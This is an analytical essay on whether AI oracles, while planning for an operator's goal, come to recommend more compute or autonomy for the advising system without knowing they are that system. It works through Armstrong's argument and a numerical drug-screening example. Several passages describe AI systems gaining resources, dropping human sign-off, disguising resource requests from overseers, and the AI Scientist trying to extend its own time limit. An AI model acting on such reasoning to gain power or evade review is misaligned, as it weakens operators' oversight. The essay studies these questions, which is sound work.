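# AI oracles that recommend resources for themselves without self-reference

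## Oracles, resource requests and the ways a plan can refer to its author

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the usual definition of an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. They examined this design as a safety measure and concluded that it might be safer than unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous.

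An oracle's answer can be about the oracle itself. Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle how to halve the time a drug project will take, and it recommends quadrupling the computing capacity of the system that advises the project and letting that system order experiments without approval. If the laboratory follows this advice, the oracle that wrote it gets more hardware and more freedom. The oracle may have sought these things for itself, or it may have worked out that the quality of advice was holding the project back and not recognised that it was the adviser.

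Three terms help distinguish these possibilities. The operator is the person or organisation that asks the question and carries out the plan, here the laboratory. The answering system is the particular system that produced the answer. The advising system is whatever system fills the role of adviser in the plan. The answering and advising systems are the same in the example, but the laboratory could ask one company's model the question and have another company's model advise the project from day to day.

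Compute is processing capacity, roughly how many chips a system can use and for how long. Autonomy is the range of steps a system can take without a person's approval. A substrate-directed plan is one that changes the hardware, compute, access or permissions on which an AI system runs. Both halves of the laboratory's advice are substrate-directed.

### Oracles, tools and agents

Discussions of oracles often mention a related idea, tool AI. According to *Tool AI* (2025), an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with AI risk. His example was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the user but does not drive the car. According to *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints the objection,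 the feature that mattered most to him was that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. A tool in this sense has no goals of its own. An oracle is defined only by its output, so it may or may not be a tool.

Much of the older writing assumes that an oracle would have a motive to gain resources or escape. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* (2024) summarises an informal argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that every oracle will resemble an agent. An oracle has to pick the few correct beliefs out of a great many incorrect ones, and Yudkowsky counts any process that does this as having the goal of holding correct beliefs. More computing power would help with that goal, and in the extreme case the oracle might conclude that it could answer a question better if it turned all the matter outside its box into computing hardware. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke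 (2017) used a cruder motive, modelling the oracle as a reward-maximiser that receives the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement. They called this assumption pessimistic and adopted it so that a design that was safe under it would also be safe in easier cases.

On either account, a plan for more hardware or more freedom begins with something the oracle is trying to get for itself. The laboratory's case requires no such goal. The operator states a goal in the question, and the system searches for steps that would achieve it. *Oracle AI* calls such a system an advisor, which gathers data and computes an answer to the informal question of what we ought to do. Most of the difficulties below concern advisors, because a system that only supplies facts has fewer occasions to propose hardware changes.

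An agent, by contrast, carries out its own plans. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. He adds that large language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that developers can embed them in larger systems that take an objective from a user, draw up a plan and carry it out, adjusting it as feedback arrives. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that the deployment of agents increased sharply during 2025 and that agents became more autonomous over the same period.

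"Oracle" is best understood as the name of an arrangement between a system and the people around it, since the same model can serve as an oracle at one time and run inside an agent at another. It is peculiar for an oracle to recommend giving the advising system more autonomy, because an operator who accepts the advice has begun to turn the oracle into an agent.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental reasoning means choosing something because it helps to reach a further goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the best-known claim about where such reasoning leads. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues more generally that many intelligent agents are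 likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, including better cognition and more resources, because these raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

Both authors were writing about agents that pursue goals of their own. An oracle plans for someone else's goal and leaves that person to carry out the plan, which changes which parts of the thesis matter. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would make a goal more likely to be realised from his claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad thinks the step from the first claim to the second is much harder to defend than people who rely on it suppose, because agents have many goals at once. For example, he would not rob a bank, even though money would help him achieve many of his goals.

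That gap matters a great deal for an agent. It is narrower for an oracle, because an operator who asks "what would best achieve this?" is asking directly for whatever would raise the chances of success, and the system can answer truthfully without pursuing anything. Thorstad's point still applies, because the operator has many goals, and a good adviser would consider how a plan might set back the others. For example, a laboratory that wants its drug sooner may also want its scientists to approve every experiment, even if the question doesn't mention it.

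Tarsney's reservation also applies to the oracle. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it can predict, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by the power they bring without substantive information about its final goals. The question put to an oracle supplies part of this information. Whether more compute for the adviser would help the drug project depends on the project's details, so no general thesis can settle it in advance. If the bottleneck is a shortage of trial patients, for example, more compute would not help at all.

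The classic argument also links self-improvement to self-knowledge. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) reasons that a system rewriting its own software might damage its own goals by mistake, so it will want to understand itself in detail first. He concludes that virtually every system will have a strong drive to model itself. This reasoning is plausible for a system that modifies itself, but much weaker when a technician employed by the operator installs the new chips, since the technician can understand the system instead.

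### Four ways to refer to the author of a plan

A person can make a plan that benefits her without knowing that it does. Suppose a city council asks an analyst to review a failing department. To keep the review fair, a clerk removes the names from the file and calls the department "Department F". According to the file, the department receives 130 new cases a month and its four caseworkers close 25 each, so the backlog grows by 30 a month. With two more caseworkers, the department would close 150 cases a month and the backlog would shrink by 20. The analyst recommends adding two posts. She works in Department F, but she doesn't recognise its totals because she has never seen them set out this way.

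Her recommendation could refer to the department in several ways, and so could an oracle's plan refer to the oracle.

The loosest way for a plan to refer to its author is by kind. "The council needs more caseworkers" mentions a type of employee but no particular department, and "more computing would shorten the project" mentions no particular system. Whether the answering system gains from the extra computing depends on where the operator puts the machines, which might go to a molecular simulation cluster that the oracle never uses. Even a very short answer can refer in this way. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine an operator who gives an oracle a list of research projects in fields such as machine learning, biotechnology and economics, asks which is most likely to succeed, and funds the one it selects. If one of the projects were a faster machine for running the oracle, the oracle could get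 it funded with a single line of output.

A plan can also refer to something by role. Descriptions such as "the department with the fastest-growing backlog" and "the system the laboratory consults" pick something out by its function or position, without indicating who or what it is. The benefit goes to whatever fits the description when the operator acts. If the laboratory changes supplier before the new hardware arrives, the new supplier's model gets the hardware. This is a natural way for a system planning on the operator's behalf to phrase its advice, because the project needs good advice but not from any particular system.

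A name or a location, by contrast, keeps referring to the same thing when circumstances change. "Department F" refers to the same department even if its backlog disappears, and "the model in that data centre" refers to the same model even if the laboratory stops consulting it. The analyst can use the label correctly throughout her report without knowing that it refers to her own department. With software, it is also harder to say what the name covers. Bostrom remarks that software agents can easily switch bodies or create exact duplicates of themselves, so a particular implementation or physical object need not matter much to them. "The model in that data centre" might mean the weights (the numbers fixed by training, which any other machine could load), one running copy of them, or the building's chips. Upgrading one of these does not automatically upgrade the others.

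A plan can also refer to its author in the first person, as "my department" or "me". The analyst could not sincerely write that her own department needs two more posts using only the information in the file. She would also have to learn that Department F is hers, which is not another fact about the department of the kind the file contains. Philosophers call such first-person attitudes *de se*, and they disagree about whether action depends on them. The corresponding knowledge in an AI system is indexical self-knowledge, which the system would express with "I" or "me", as in "I am the advising system".

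The wording of an answer is poor evidence of whether a system knows that it is the adviser. A language model may produce "give me more compute" by imitating human writing, in which people often ask for things on their own behalf. A system that does know it is the adviser could still write "the advising system" throughout, as a civil servant writes "the department".

### Benefit, reason and knowledge

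People who find the laboratory's answer suspicious may have any of three claims in mind: that the answer benefits the system that gave it, that the system chose the answer because of that benefit, or that the system knows it benefits. These claims are easy to confuse because all three are true in ordinary human self-dealing. An official who awards a contract to his own firm gains from it, does it for the gain, and knows the firm is his.

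The claim about benefit concerns only consequences. An observer can check it by finding out which machines received the new chips and which system received the new permissions, without needing a theory of what happened inside the model. "Benefit" here means only an increase in compute, access or freedom to act, and does not imply that the system has welfare or would mind going without these things.

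The claim about the reason is harder to test, and it is ambiguous. The analyst recommended more staff because more staff would reduce the backlog, so in one sense she did choose the plan for the good it would do Department F, but the fact that Department F is hers played no part. One can check this by giving her the same figures from another department. If she again asks for two posts, her connection with the department made no difference. The same test applies in principle to an oracle. An oracle may recommend more compute for the advising system because better advice would speed up the project. That recommendation is meant to strengthen the adviser, but it is self-serving in the ordinary sense only if it would weaken or disappear once another system filled the role.

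A system can have a lot of information about a model, including its size, its maker and the address of its data centre, without knowing that it is that model. Researchers use the broader term "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in.

The three can occur separately, in most of the possible combinations. A judge ruling on a dispute about judges' pay may knowingly gain from the ruling and still decide on the law alone. An analyst who wrongly believed that Department F was hers might ask for four posts for it where two would do. Her reason would be self-serving, but the posts would go to a department other than her own and she would gain nothing. If developers kept only the systems that had gained machines through their own advice, that benefit would help explain why the surviving systems give such advice, even if none of them knew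 about it.

In the case of the anonymised file, the analyst benefits from her plan without knowing it and without self-serving reasons. Nobody would call her corrupt or find it odd that careful work on the council's problem led her to a plan that enlarged her own department. The case of an oracle is less obvious, because people often take a plan to strengthen its own hardware and powers as a sign that the system has a conception of itself and is looking after its interests. The question is whether planning for the operator's goal can by itself lead a system to recommend more compute or autonomy for itself without knowing that it is the system concerned.

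## The argument that an oracle's best plan is to strengthen the oracle

The argument that planning alone could produce such a recommendation grew out of a 2012 dispute about tool AI. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky divides planning software's work into two steps. The software first calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, for a person to accept or reject. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose the display version, and that such a tool would have no reason to trick anyone. Yudkowsky replied a month later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He called the system a planning oracle and argued that it would need most of the difficult parts of an agent: a way to work out what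 the user values, a model of the world, a way to search for plans and a way to explain them. Any of these could go wrong, and he thought that telling the system to make suggestions without acting was "just more English" until someone had turned it into mathematics.

Stuart Armstrong, first author of *Thinking inside the box*, considered what the best plans would contain. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he pointed out that a tool would plan with everything its users had available, including the tool itself. He developed this into an argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), a forum post of a few paragraphs that came out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey.

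### Armstrong's premises

The argument starts with the operator, whom Armstrong calls the controller, asking the tool for the best plan to achieve some goal. The plan has to be realistic, so it can use only the resources the operator has, such as energy, money and social power. The best plans use these resources most effectively and economically.

Armstrong then adds the AI to the list of resources. A capable AI system is a resource for a laboratory in much the same way as its microscopes, cash and good relationship with the local hospital, so a planner that left the system out would have an incomplete list.

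Armstrong's remaining premise is that the AI is a special kind of resource, "uniquely effective at what it does". It is smart, potentially powerful and perhaps able to improve itself. A plan that uses it fully should therefore beat one that leaves it answering occasional questions. He concludes that for almost any goal, the tool's best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

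This conclusion is about autonomy, but the same premises support recommending more compute wherever it would help the project more than anything else the money could buy. The operator has to take the money for compute from some other part of the plan. Granting autonomy can take almost no time or money, so a planner that considers only those will find little reason against it. Its main drawback is risk, which affects the ranking only if the operator's question, or the tool's interpretation of the question, includes it.

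A plan can also strengthen the tool without mentioning an upgrade. Armstrong lists several indirect versions: a complicated plan that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, a plan that copies the tool's software into an agent design, and a plan that gets people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. The last seems the most likely to turn up in practice. Nobody can predict the result of every experiment in a drug project, so a plan that brings the laboratory back for advice after each result will usually beat a schedule fixed on the first day. *Tools versus agents* argues that a plan works better if the AI oversees it, so the AI will give higher ratings to plans that bring people back for more feedback. As Armstrong put it, "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will". If people always come back and always comply, the tool is directing the project even though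 it only answers questions.

### Replacing "me" with "the controller's AI"

Armstrong words the winning plan as "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", but his argument works just as well with "the controller's AI" in place of "me", because none of his premises requires the tool to know who it is. To count the AI among the resources, the tool needs an inventory that includes it, perhaps as "one AI system, currently used for advice". To judge how effective the system is, it needs a record of how the system's advice has turned out. To judge the upgrade, it needs to know what extra chips or wider permissions do for systems of that type. An outside consultant could find all of this in the laboratory's files, and she would reach the same conclusion and write "turn your AI into an agent".

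In the discussion under Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents*, a reader objected that a system capable of planning its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. Armstrong replied that the tool could simply be listing plans by quality, and that the top plan could be to use a certain piece of software as an agent, where that software is the tool itself. The post's closing remark that the tool is "motivated" to have people make it into an agent therefore overstates the argument. A system needs only a way of scoring plans to rank one first, and here the score comes from the operator's goal.

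Karnofsky had already described a similar recommendation and saw nothing strange in it. Some people had objected that a tool would have to gather data to score its options. He answered, in *Objection 2*, that a tool takes its data as given, and that if more data would help most, it can openly recommend collecting more and explain why and how. People could later let it collect data with fewer human checks, once experience showed which checks were safe to skip. So software that Karnofsky describes as having no motivations recommends giving the adviser wider access to data, and people eventually give the adviser more autonomy. He and Armstrong agree that a tool could give this kind of advice but disagree about how worrying that is.

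Armstrong also suggests that the tool might mislead people about this part of its plan. One reader thought that a single-minded system would have no use for disguise. Armstrong replied that if people would block an open request for resources, the same plan under a harmless description would be more likely to succeed, and so would rank higher. This argument needs two assumptions beyond the premises above, that the tool scores descriptions as well as plans and that it predicts how people will react to its answer. A tool that scores actions and then displays the result by a fixed procedure does neither.

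### Objections from Armstrong's readers

The planner can recommend strengthening the oracle using knowledge about a machine, without knowing that it is that machine. An engineer can know how a model's error rate falls as its owners add chips, and the planner can use the same information in the same way. To recommend buying compute, it may not even need the machine's internal details, since published performance figures could be enough. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the planner being aware of its own internal details, which one reader suggested tools need in order to think about modifying themselves and so become agents.

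The reader was right that a tool without this awareness might devise a plan that accidentally destroys the tool. In another example from the same discussion, a machine has two modules, each useful for one type of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of one type as cheaply as possible, and it sells the other module on eBay because the proceeds reduce the total cost. The sale weakens the machine, and its owner may later regret it. We should expect such plans if the planning really serves the operator's goal. Such a planner will recommend more hardware for the adviser or scrap what it has, depending on the project.

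Another reader thought the wording of the instruction would prevent the problem. They argued that a tool does nothing by default, so creating an agent would violate an instruction to do a finite task and then stop. Armstrong replied that the order to stop ends the tool's calculation but doesn't limit the content of its answer, so the tool could stop after suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent. To rule this out, the operator would have to require that the tool's hardware and software affect the future as little as possible, and Armstrong regarded the problem of writing such a requirement as unsolved. His logic is right, but finite tasks still help by making a permanent agent less useful. A laboratory that wants one compound tested by Friday would gain little from such an agent, and the trouble of setting one up would probably rule it out. A firm that wants to make as much money as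 possible has more reason to set one up, because it could benefit from the agent in everything it does afterwards.

A reader pointed out that someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu. Someone replied that Google has drastically narrowed the search, presumably by hand. A route planner chooses only among sequences of roads, so it can't recommend buying more servers for itself, however much that might help drivers. Armstrong's argument therefore applies only to systems whose possible answers include changes to AI systems, such as a language model that answers open questions in ordinary prose.

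A better objection from the same exchange is that a system with a human-level grasp of language would use context to narrow the search for itself. Thorstad tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours in order to run medical trials. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider infecting people with tumours. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. One conversation is thin evidence, particularly as Thorstad named the bad option himself, but common sense can plausibly rule out plans the operator would obviously hate. It would not rule out extra chips for the adviser, because laboratories buy equipment all the time and a system that understands what people want has no reason to exclude them. Letting the system order experiments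 without approval is less clear, and a considerate adviser would at least mention that the scientists might prefer to keep approving them.

The most sceptical readers thought the argument too hypothetical. One expected future tools to develop from earlier tools that had not turned themselves into agents, and asked why that pattern should break. Earlier in the exchange, Armstrong had said that the claim would certainly be true in a toy situation with two designs, one plainly a tool and the other plainly an agent, where the tool's top plan is to become the agent. He conceded that finding out how far the claim generalised would be a much longer project. A toy case is easy to construct with numbers, and it is enough to show that a planner could recommend strengthening itself without referring to itself. How often real systems would do so depends mainly on whether the AI is as effective a resource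 as Armstrong supposes.

### Is the adviser the best thing to improve?

A resource can be very effective without being the best one to improve. The best surgeon in a hospital may already have every instrument she can use, while patients wait for beds. Whether the AI is the best thing to improve depends on whether the next sum of money or hour of work would achieve more if the operator spent it on the AI than on something else.

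In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow distinguishes what would be useful from what it is rational to pursue, much as Thorstad does, but puts more emphasis on the drawbacks of the pursuit. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its own cognition or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

The same test applies to an oracle's advice. Upgrading the oracle is worth recommending if the upgrade saves more money and time over the rest of the project than it takes, and if no other use of the resources would save more. An upgrade could easily pass this test for a long, difficult project that is short of good advice, but it would not for most errands.

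Gallow also asks what one could predict about an AI without knowing anything about its desires. He models them as a random draw from all the desires it could have, and proves that the AI is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, some are more likely than others to be the one it prefers most. If the strengths of its desires also follow a normal distribution, these are the options that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an option leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible outcomes. An option with one certain outcome scores 1, and an option with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. A high score means that the option's value to the AI could lie further from the average in either direction, so the option is more likely to be the best of the set and also more likely to be the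 worst.

He finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards options that allow more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources or improving one's own mind. Self-improvement may even be slightly less likely than other options, because the AI can't tell in advance what it would choose once it was smarter. In comments on a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow noted that one bias favours plans for gaining power, because they allow more choices later, while another counts against them, because they leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

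These results are a good reason not to assume that every AI will seek more compute. They have less force against Armstrong's argument, because there the operator's question sets the goal instead of a random draw of desires. The general bias against leaving things to chance no longer applies, since Gallow derives it from the randomness of the desires. His doubt about self-improvement still matters in practice, because a planner can estimate from experience what ten more chemists would contribute but would have to guess what a much more capable adviser would think of.

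Other criticisms of the convergence thesis also apply differently when an operator sets the goal. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. An operator can supply one in the question, and the choice affects the answer. For example, the plan most likely to finish within two years might include a lot of compute, while the plan with the lowest expected cost might include none. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rational agents must preserve their own goals. This does not affect Armstrong's argument, because the tool is planning for the operator's goal and need not have one of its own to preserve.

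The question of degree is harder for Armstrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of instrumental convergence, concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude gives an incentive but not a prediction. Armstrong also gives only a direction. Better advice usually helps, so there is usually some reason to improve the adviser. But this doesn't settle whether the improvement should come first or fifteenth on the list, or whether the laboratory should buy one more rack of chips or a new data centre. His claim about "almost any goal" is too strong. The argument is much more convincing for long, difficult projects in which the AI's contribution is the bottleneck.

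However, the recommendation might appear more often than it should, because real planners can't examine every plan. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Rubik's Cube, where a computer can work out the exact length of any solution it looks at, but nobody has a method that finds the shortest solution for every position. A planner returns a good plan that it was able to find, which depends partly on what is easy for it to invent. "Improve the adviser, then ask again" is very easy to invent, because it fits almost any project and requires no idea of how to cure the disease. A system might therefore recommend a better adviser because it can't work out a cure.

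### Gwern's economic argument

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This could happen even if the tool never recommended it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that there will always be pressure in this direction, for two main reasons. The first is economic. Gwern writes that people want good advice about the route less than they want to reach their destination without having to drive.

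Much of the pressure comes from how slow people are. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed, and a competitor without an overseer has a large advantage. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. From around 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his reply to Karnofsky. He noted that a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's input, because for most of what software does, human advice is too much trouble to get or adds too little.

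Gwern gives more weight to the second reason, that agents will be more intelligent than tools because acting lets them choose which data to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level through self-play, which let it explore positions that never occurred in those games. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

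Gwern's economic argument would hold even if no tool recommended anything about itself, and Armstrong's would hold even if customers were happy with tools. In practice the two will be hard to tell apart, because Armstrong's tool would find the same facts that would persuade Gwern's customers. If waiting for busy scientists to approve experiments takes up half of a drug project, both a manager and a system looking for ways to halve the project's length can notice this. The growth in the use of agents that Bengio and colleagues reported for 2025 is what we would expect if Gwern is right. It would support Armstrong's argument only if developers had been acting on the advice of their own systems.

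## A planning problem worked through with numbers

An invented example shows when it is best to buy more compute for an advising system. A laboratory has $11 million to find a compound that works against a disease. It can spend the money on screening, which means testing compounds, or on compute for its advising system, which chooses the compounds to test. It asks an oracle how to divide the money to maximize the chance of finding at least one compound that works.

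The oracle receives a project file that refers to the adviser as "the advising system". The oracle is that system, but the file doesn't include this fact.

Suppose the laboratory spends c million on compute and the remaining 11 − c million on screening. The number of working compounds it can expect to find is:

expected successes = 0.04 × (11 − c) × (1 + c)^a

The figure 0.04 is the average number of successes per million dollars of screening with the current adviser, so the laboratory would need to spend 25 million to expect one success. The adviser already runs on compute worth 1 million, and the purchase brings the total to 1 + c. The exponent a measures how much the adviser's choices improve with more compute. Quadrupling the compute leaves the share of tested compounds that work unchanged if a is 0, doubles it if a is 1/2, and quadruples it if a is 1.

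The laboratory cares about the chance of at least one success. That chance is 1 − e^(−S) when many compounds each have a small, independent chance of working, where S is the expected number of successes and e is about 2.718. If the laboratory buys no compute, S is 0.44, so the chance of at least one success is about 36%.

### How much compute the plan buys

With a at 1/2, the possible plans compare as follows.

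| Compute for the adviser | Screening | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 million | 0.44 | 36% |
| 1 million | 10 million | 0.57 | 43% |
| 3 million | 8 million | 0.64 | 47% |
| 5 million | 6 million | 0.59 | 44% |
| 8 million | 3 million | 0.36 | 30% |

The best plan spends $3 million on compute. This quadruples the adviser's compute, doubles each test's chance of success, and leaves $8 million for tests. Ordinary budgeting therefore leads the oracle to recommend quadrupling the adviser's computing capacity. Beyond $3 million, more compute still improves the advice, but the laboratory loses more from the tests it can no longer afford. If it spends $8 million on compute, each test is three times as likely to succeed as at the start, but the laboratory would do better to buy no compute.

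For other values of a, consider moving a small sum from screening to compute. For each million moved, the amount of screening falls by a fraction 1/(11 − c) and the yield improves by a fraction a/(1 + c). The best purchase makes these fractions equal, which happens when c = (11a − 1)/(1 + a). If a is below 1/11, this formula gives a negative c, and the plan buys no compute because even the first dollar would do more good in screening. At a = 1/11, doubling the adviser's compute would improve its yield by only about 6.5%.

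The size of the project also matters. With a budget of B million, the threshold for a becomes 1/B. If a is 1/2, a laboratory with less than 2 million to spend should buy no compute, while one with a very large budget should spend close to a third of it on the adviser. Better advice improves every later test, and a bigger project has more tests. Armstrong's claim in *Tools want to become agents* was about turning the AI into an agent, but his reasoning, if extended to compute, holds up better for big projects than for small ones.

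The upgrade also looks good partly because the laboratory has only two things to buy. If it could also buy better robots, and spending on them improved the yield in the same way as spending on the adviser, the best plan would spend 2.25 million on each, and the chance of success would rise to about 57%. If the robots had an exponent of 1 while the adviser's stayed at 1/2, the adviser's share would fall to 1.6 million. An oracle that left the robots out of its calculation would recommend too much compute for the adviser, whether the adviser was the oracle itself or another system.

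### A rival for the adviser's job

Suppose the file also describes a rival from another company. On the same starting compute, the rival would give equally good advice, but it improves faster as it gets more (a = 1). If the laboratory switches to the rival, the best plan gives the rival 5 million. The laboratory can then expect 1.44 successes and has about a 76% chance of at least one, compared with 47% if it keeps its present adviser.

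The oracle therefore recommends that the laboratory replace the adviser and buy the chips for the replacement. The oracle would gain nothing from this plan and would lose its role in the project. It plans the same way as before, favouring whichever system would do most for the laboratory as adviser.

Switching would probably cost something, since the laboratory's staff would have to move their data and learn a new system. The rival remains the better choice as long as switching costs less than 4 million. If it cost exactly 4 million, the laboratory would have 7 million left and would spend 3 million on compute and 4 million on screening. It could then expect 0.64 successes, the same as with its current adviser.

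An operator could use this to test the reasons behind a recommendation. If switching to the rival cost 1 million, the laboratory would have a 70% chance with it. An oracle that still recommended the present adviser would have misjudged one of the systems, or it might be loyal to one of them. But recommending the present adviser is not by itself evidence of loyalty. If the rival's exponent were 0.2, the present adviser would be the better choice, and an oracle planning only for the laboratory would recommend keeping it and buying it more compute. Someone who saw only that answer might mistake it for self-preservation.

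### Dropping the scientists' sign-off

The laboratory could also give its adviser more autonomy. At present a scientist signs off every experiment, which slows the work. Suppose the laboratory could screen 50% more compounds for the same money without sign-off. With the present adviser and $3 million of compute, expected successes would rise from 0.64 to 0.96, and the chance of at least one success from 47% to about 62%. The best amount to spend on compute would still be $3 million, because dropping sign-off multiplies the expected successes of every plan by the same factor.

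Dropping sign-off costs nothing. If the laboratory dropped it without buying compute, its chance would rise from 36% to 48%, slightly more than it would gain from the compute alone. An oracle that considered only money and yield would therefore recommend autonomy even more strongly than compute.

However, unreviewed work might ruin the project, for example if the adviser orders an experiment that contaminates the laboratory's whole stock of compounds. If the probability of ruin is p, the chance of success without sign-off is (1 − p) × 62%. This is higher than the 47% chance with sign-off only if p is below about 23%. With a 10% risk of ruin, the laboratory would have a 56% chance of success without sign-off, so the oracle should recommend dropping it. With a 30% risk, that chance would be only 43%, so the oracle should recommend keeping sign-off.

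The threshold depends on what the laboratory wants. If it wanted as many working compounds as possible instead of just one, it should accept any risk below a third. The extra successes from faster work are less useful to a laboratory that needs only one compound.

The acceptable risk of ruin also depends on the project's chance of success with sign-off. With the rival as adviser, that chance is 76%. Dropping sign-off would raise it to 88% if there were no risk of ruin, so the laboratory should accept a risk of at most about 14%. The case for autonomy is weaker here with the better adviser, because the laboratory has more to lose and less to gain. Better advice alone therefore doesn't establish Armstrong's view that turning the AI into an agent becomes a better plan as the AI gets smarter. That view could still be true if a smarter AI were also much less likely to ruin the project.

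### Adding "I am the adviser"

Suppose the operator adds a line to the file telling the oracle that it is the advising system. The oracle ranks plans by their chances of success, which depend on the budget, the yield of screening, the returns to compute, the time lost to sign-off and the risk of ruin. Learning which system it is changes none of these. Buying $3 million of compute still gives the laboratory a better chance than buying none, and switching to the rival still gives it a better chance than either. The oracle could now write "give me more compute" instead of "give the advising system more compute", but it would be recommending the same purchase.

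The added line can change the ranking only if it changes the estimated chance of success of at least one plan, and even then it may not. If the oracle raised its estimate of every plan's yield by a tenth, for example, the best purchase would still be 3 million.

The line could, for example, change the oracle's estimate of how useful the adviser is. The oracle may have read test results showing that a model called K has an exponent of only 0.2, without knowing that K is the adviser. If it learns that it is both K and the adviser, it should cut the purchase from 3 million to 1 million. The line "the advising system is K" would have had the same effect without using the first person, both on this oracle and on any other that had read the results.

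The line could also change how the oracle expects the laboratory and the adviser to carry out the plan. Suppose the file gives a 30% risk of ruin, based on other laboratories' experience with similar advisers, and the oracle therefore recommends keeping sign-off. When the oracle learns that it will be ordering the experiments, it may predict that it would avoid the dangerous ones, lower its estimate to 10%, and recommend dropping sign-off. An operator should be wary of this reasoning, since sign-off is meant to avoid relying on the adviser's opinion of its own judgement. If the scientists are reluctant to follow advice that benefits the system giving it, the oracle should also expect them to carry out less of the plan, which would count against recommending it.

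All this assumes that the oracle scores plans only by the laboratory's goal. If it also scored plans higher for making the oracle itself bigger or freer, it would have to identify which system it was before it could score them.

### What the recommendation requires

The oracle can recommend more compute or autonomy for the adviser without information about its own identity, but only if several other conditions hold.

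The upgrade has to be among the plans the oracle considers. If the operator asks which compounds to screen with the 11 million, the question fixes c at 0, and the laboratory won't find out that an upgrade would help.

The oracle also needs an estimate of what extra compute would do for the adviser. An oracle that treats the adviser's abilities as fixed assumes that a is 0 and will always recommend spending everything on screening. A wrong estimate in either direction can lower the laboratory's chance of success. If a is 1/2 and the oracle assumes 0, the laboratory doesn't buy the upgrade and has a 36% chance instead of 47%. If a is 0 and the oracle assumes 1/2, the laboratory spends 3 million on useless chips and its chance falls to 27%. An operator who receives this kind of recommendation should ask how the oracle arrived at its estimate, and ideally test the adviser on rented compute before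 buying any.

New chips can only improve later advice, so a system that aims solely to make one answer correct gains nothing by recommending them in that answer. In the example, the adviser's goal extends beyond its present answer because the operator's question covers the whole screening programme, and the adviser will choose many compounds after the chips arrive.

The oracle also recommends dropping sign-off only if it ignores the value of review or gives it little weight. Sometimes this will be right, for instance if the scientists approve everything without reading it. But the value of review is easy to underestimate, and the example leaves most of it out by counting only the risk of ruining this project. Scientists who review experiments also catch wasteful ones and notice when the adviser has misunderstood what they want. An accident could also injure someone or close the laboratory,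 which would be much worse than failing to find a compound. Even within the example, ignoring review can be a serious mistake. An oracle that ignored the risk of ruin would put the chance of success without sign-off at 62%. If the true risk were 40%, the actual chance would be 37%, hardly better than if the laboratory had bought no compute and kept sign-off.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

A real system has tried to get more computing time for a task, although it was an agent, not an oracle. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, which uses language models to think up machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the project's own report, states that when experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of speeding them up.

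This shows that a system may try to loosen a limit on computing simply because the limit is in the way of its task. Nothing in the report suggests that the system had itself in mind. But the incident is weak evidence for the kind of planning in the example, because there is no sign that the system compared the benefits of more computing with other uses of the resources. The extra time also went to the experiment, not to the language model that edited the code. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a simpler explanation from Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the incident. He said that the coding tool works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. Here the error was that the experiment had run out of time.

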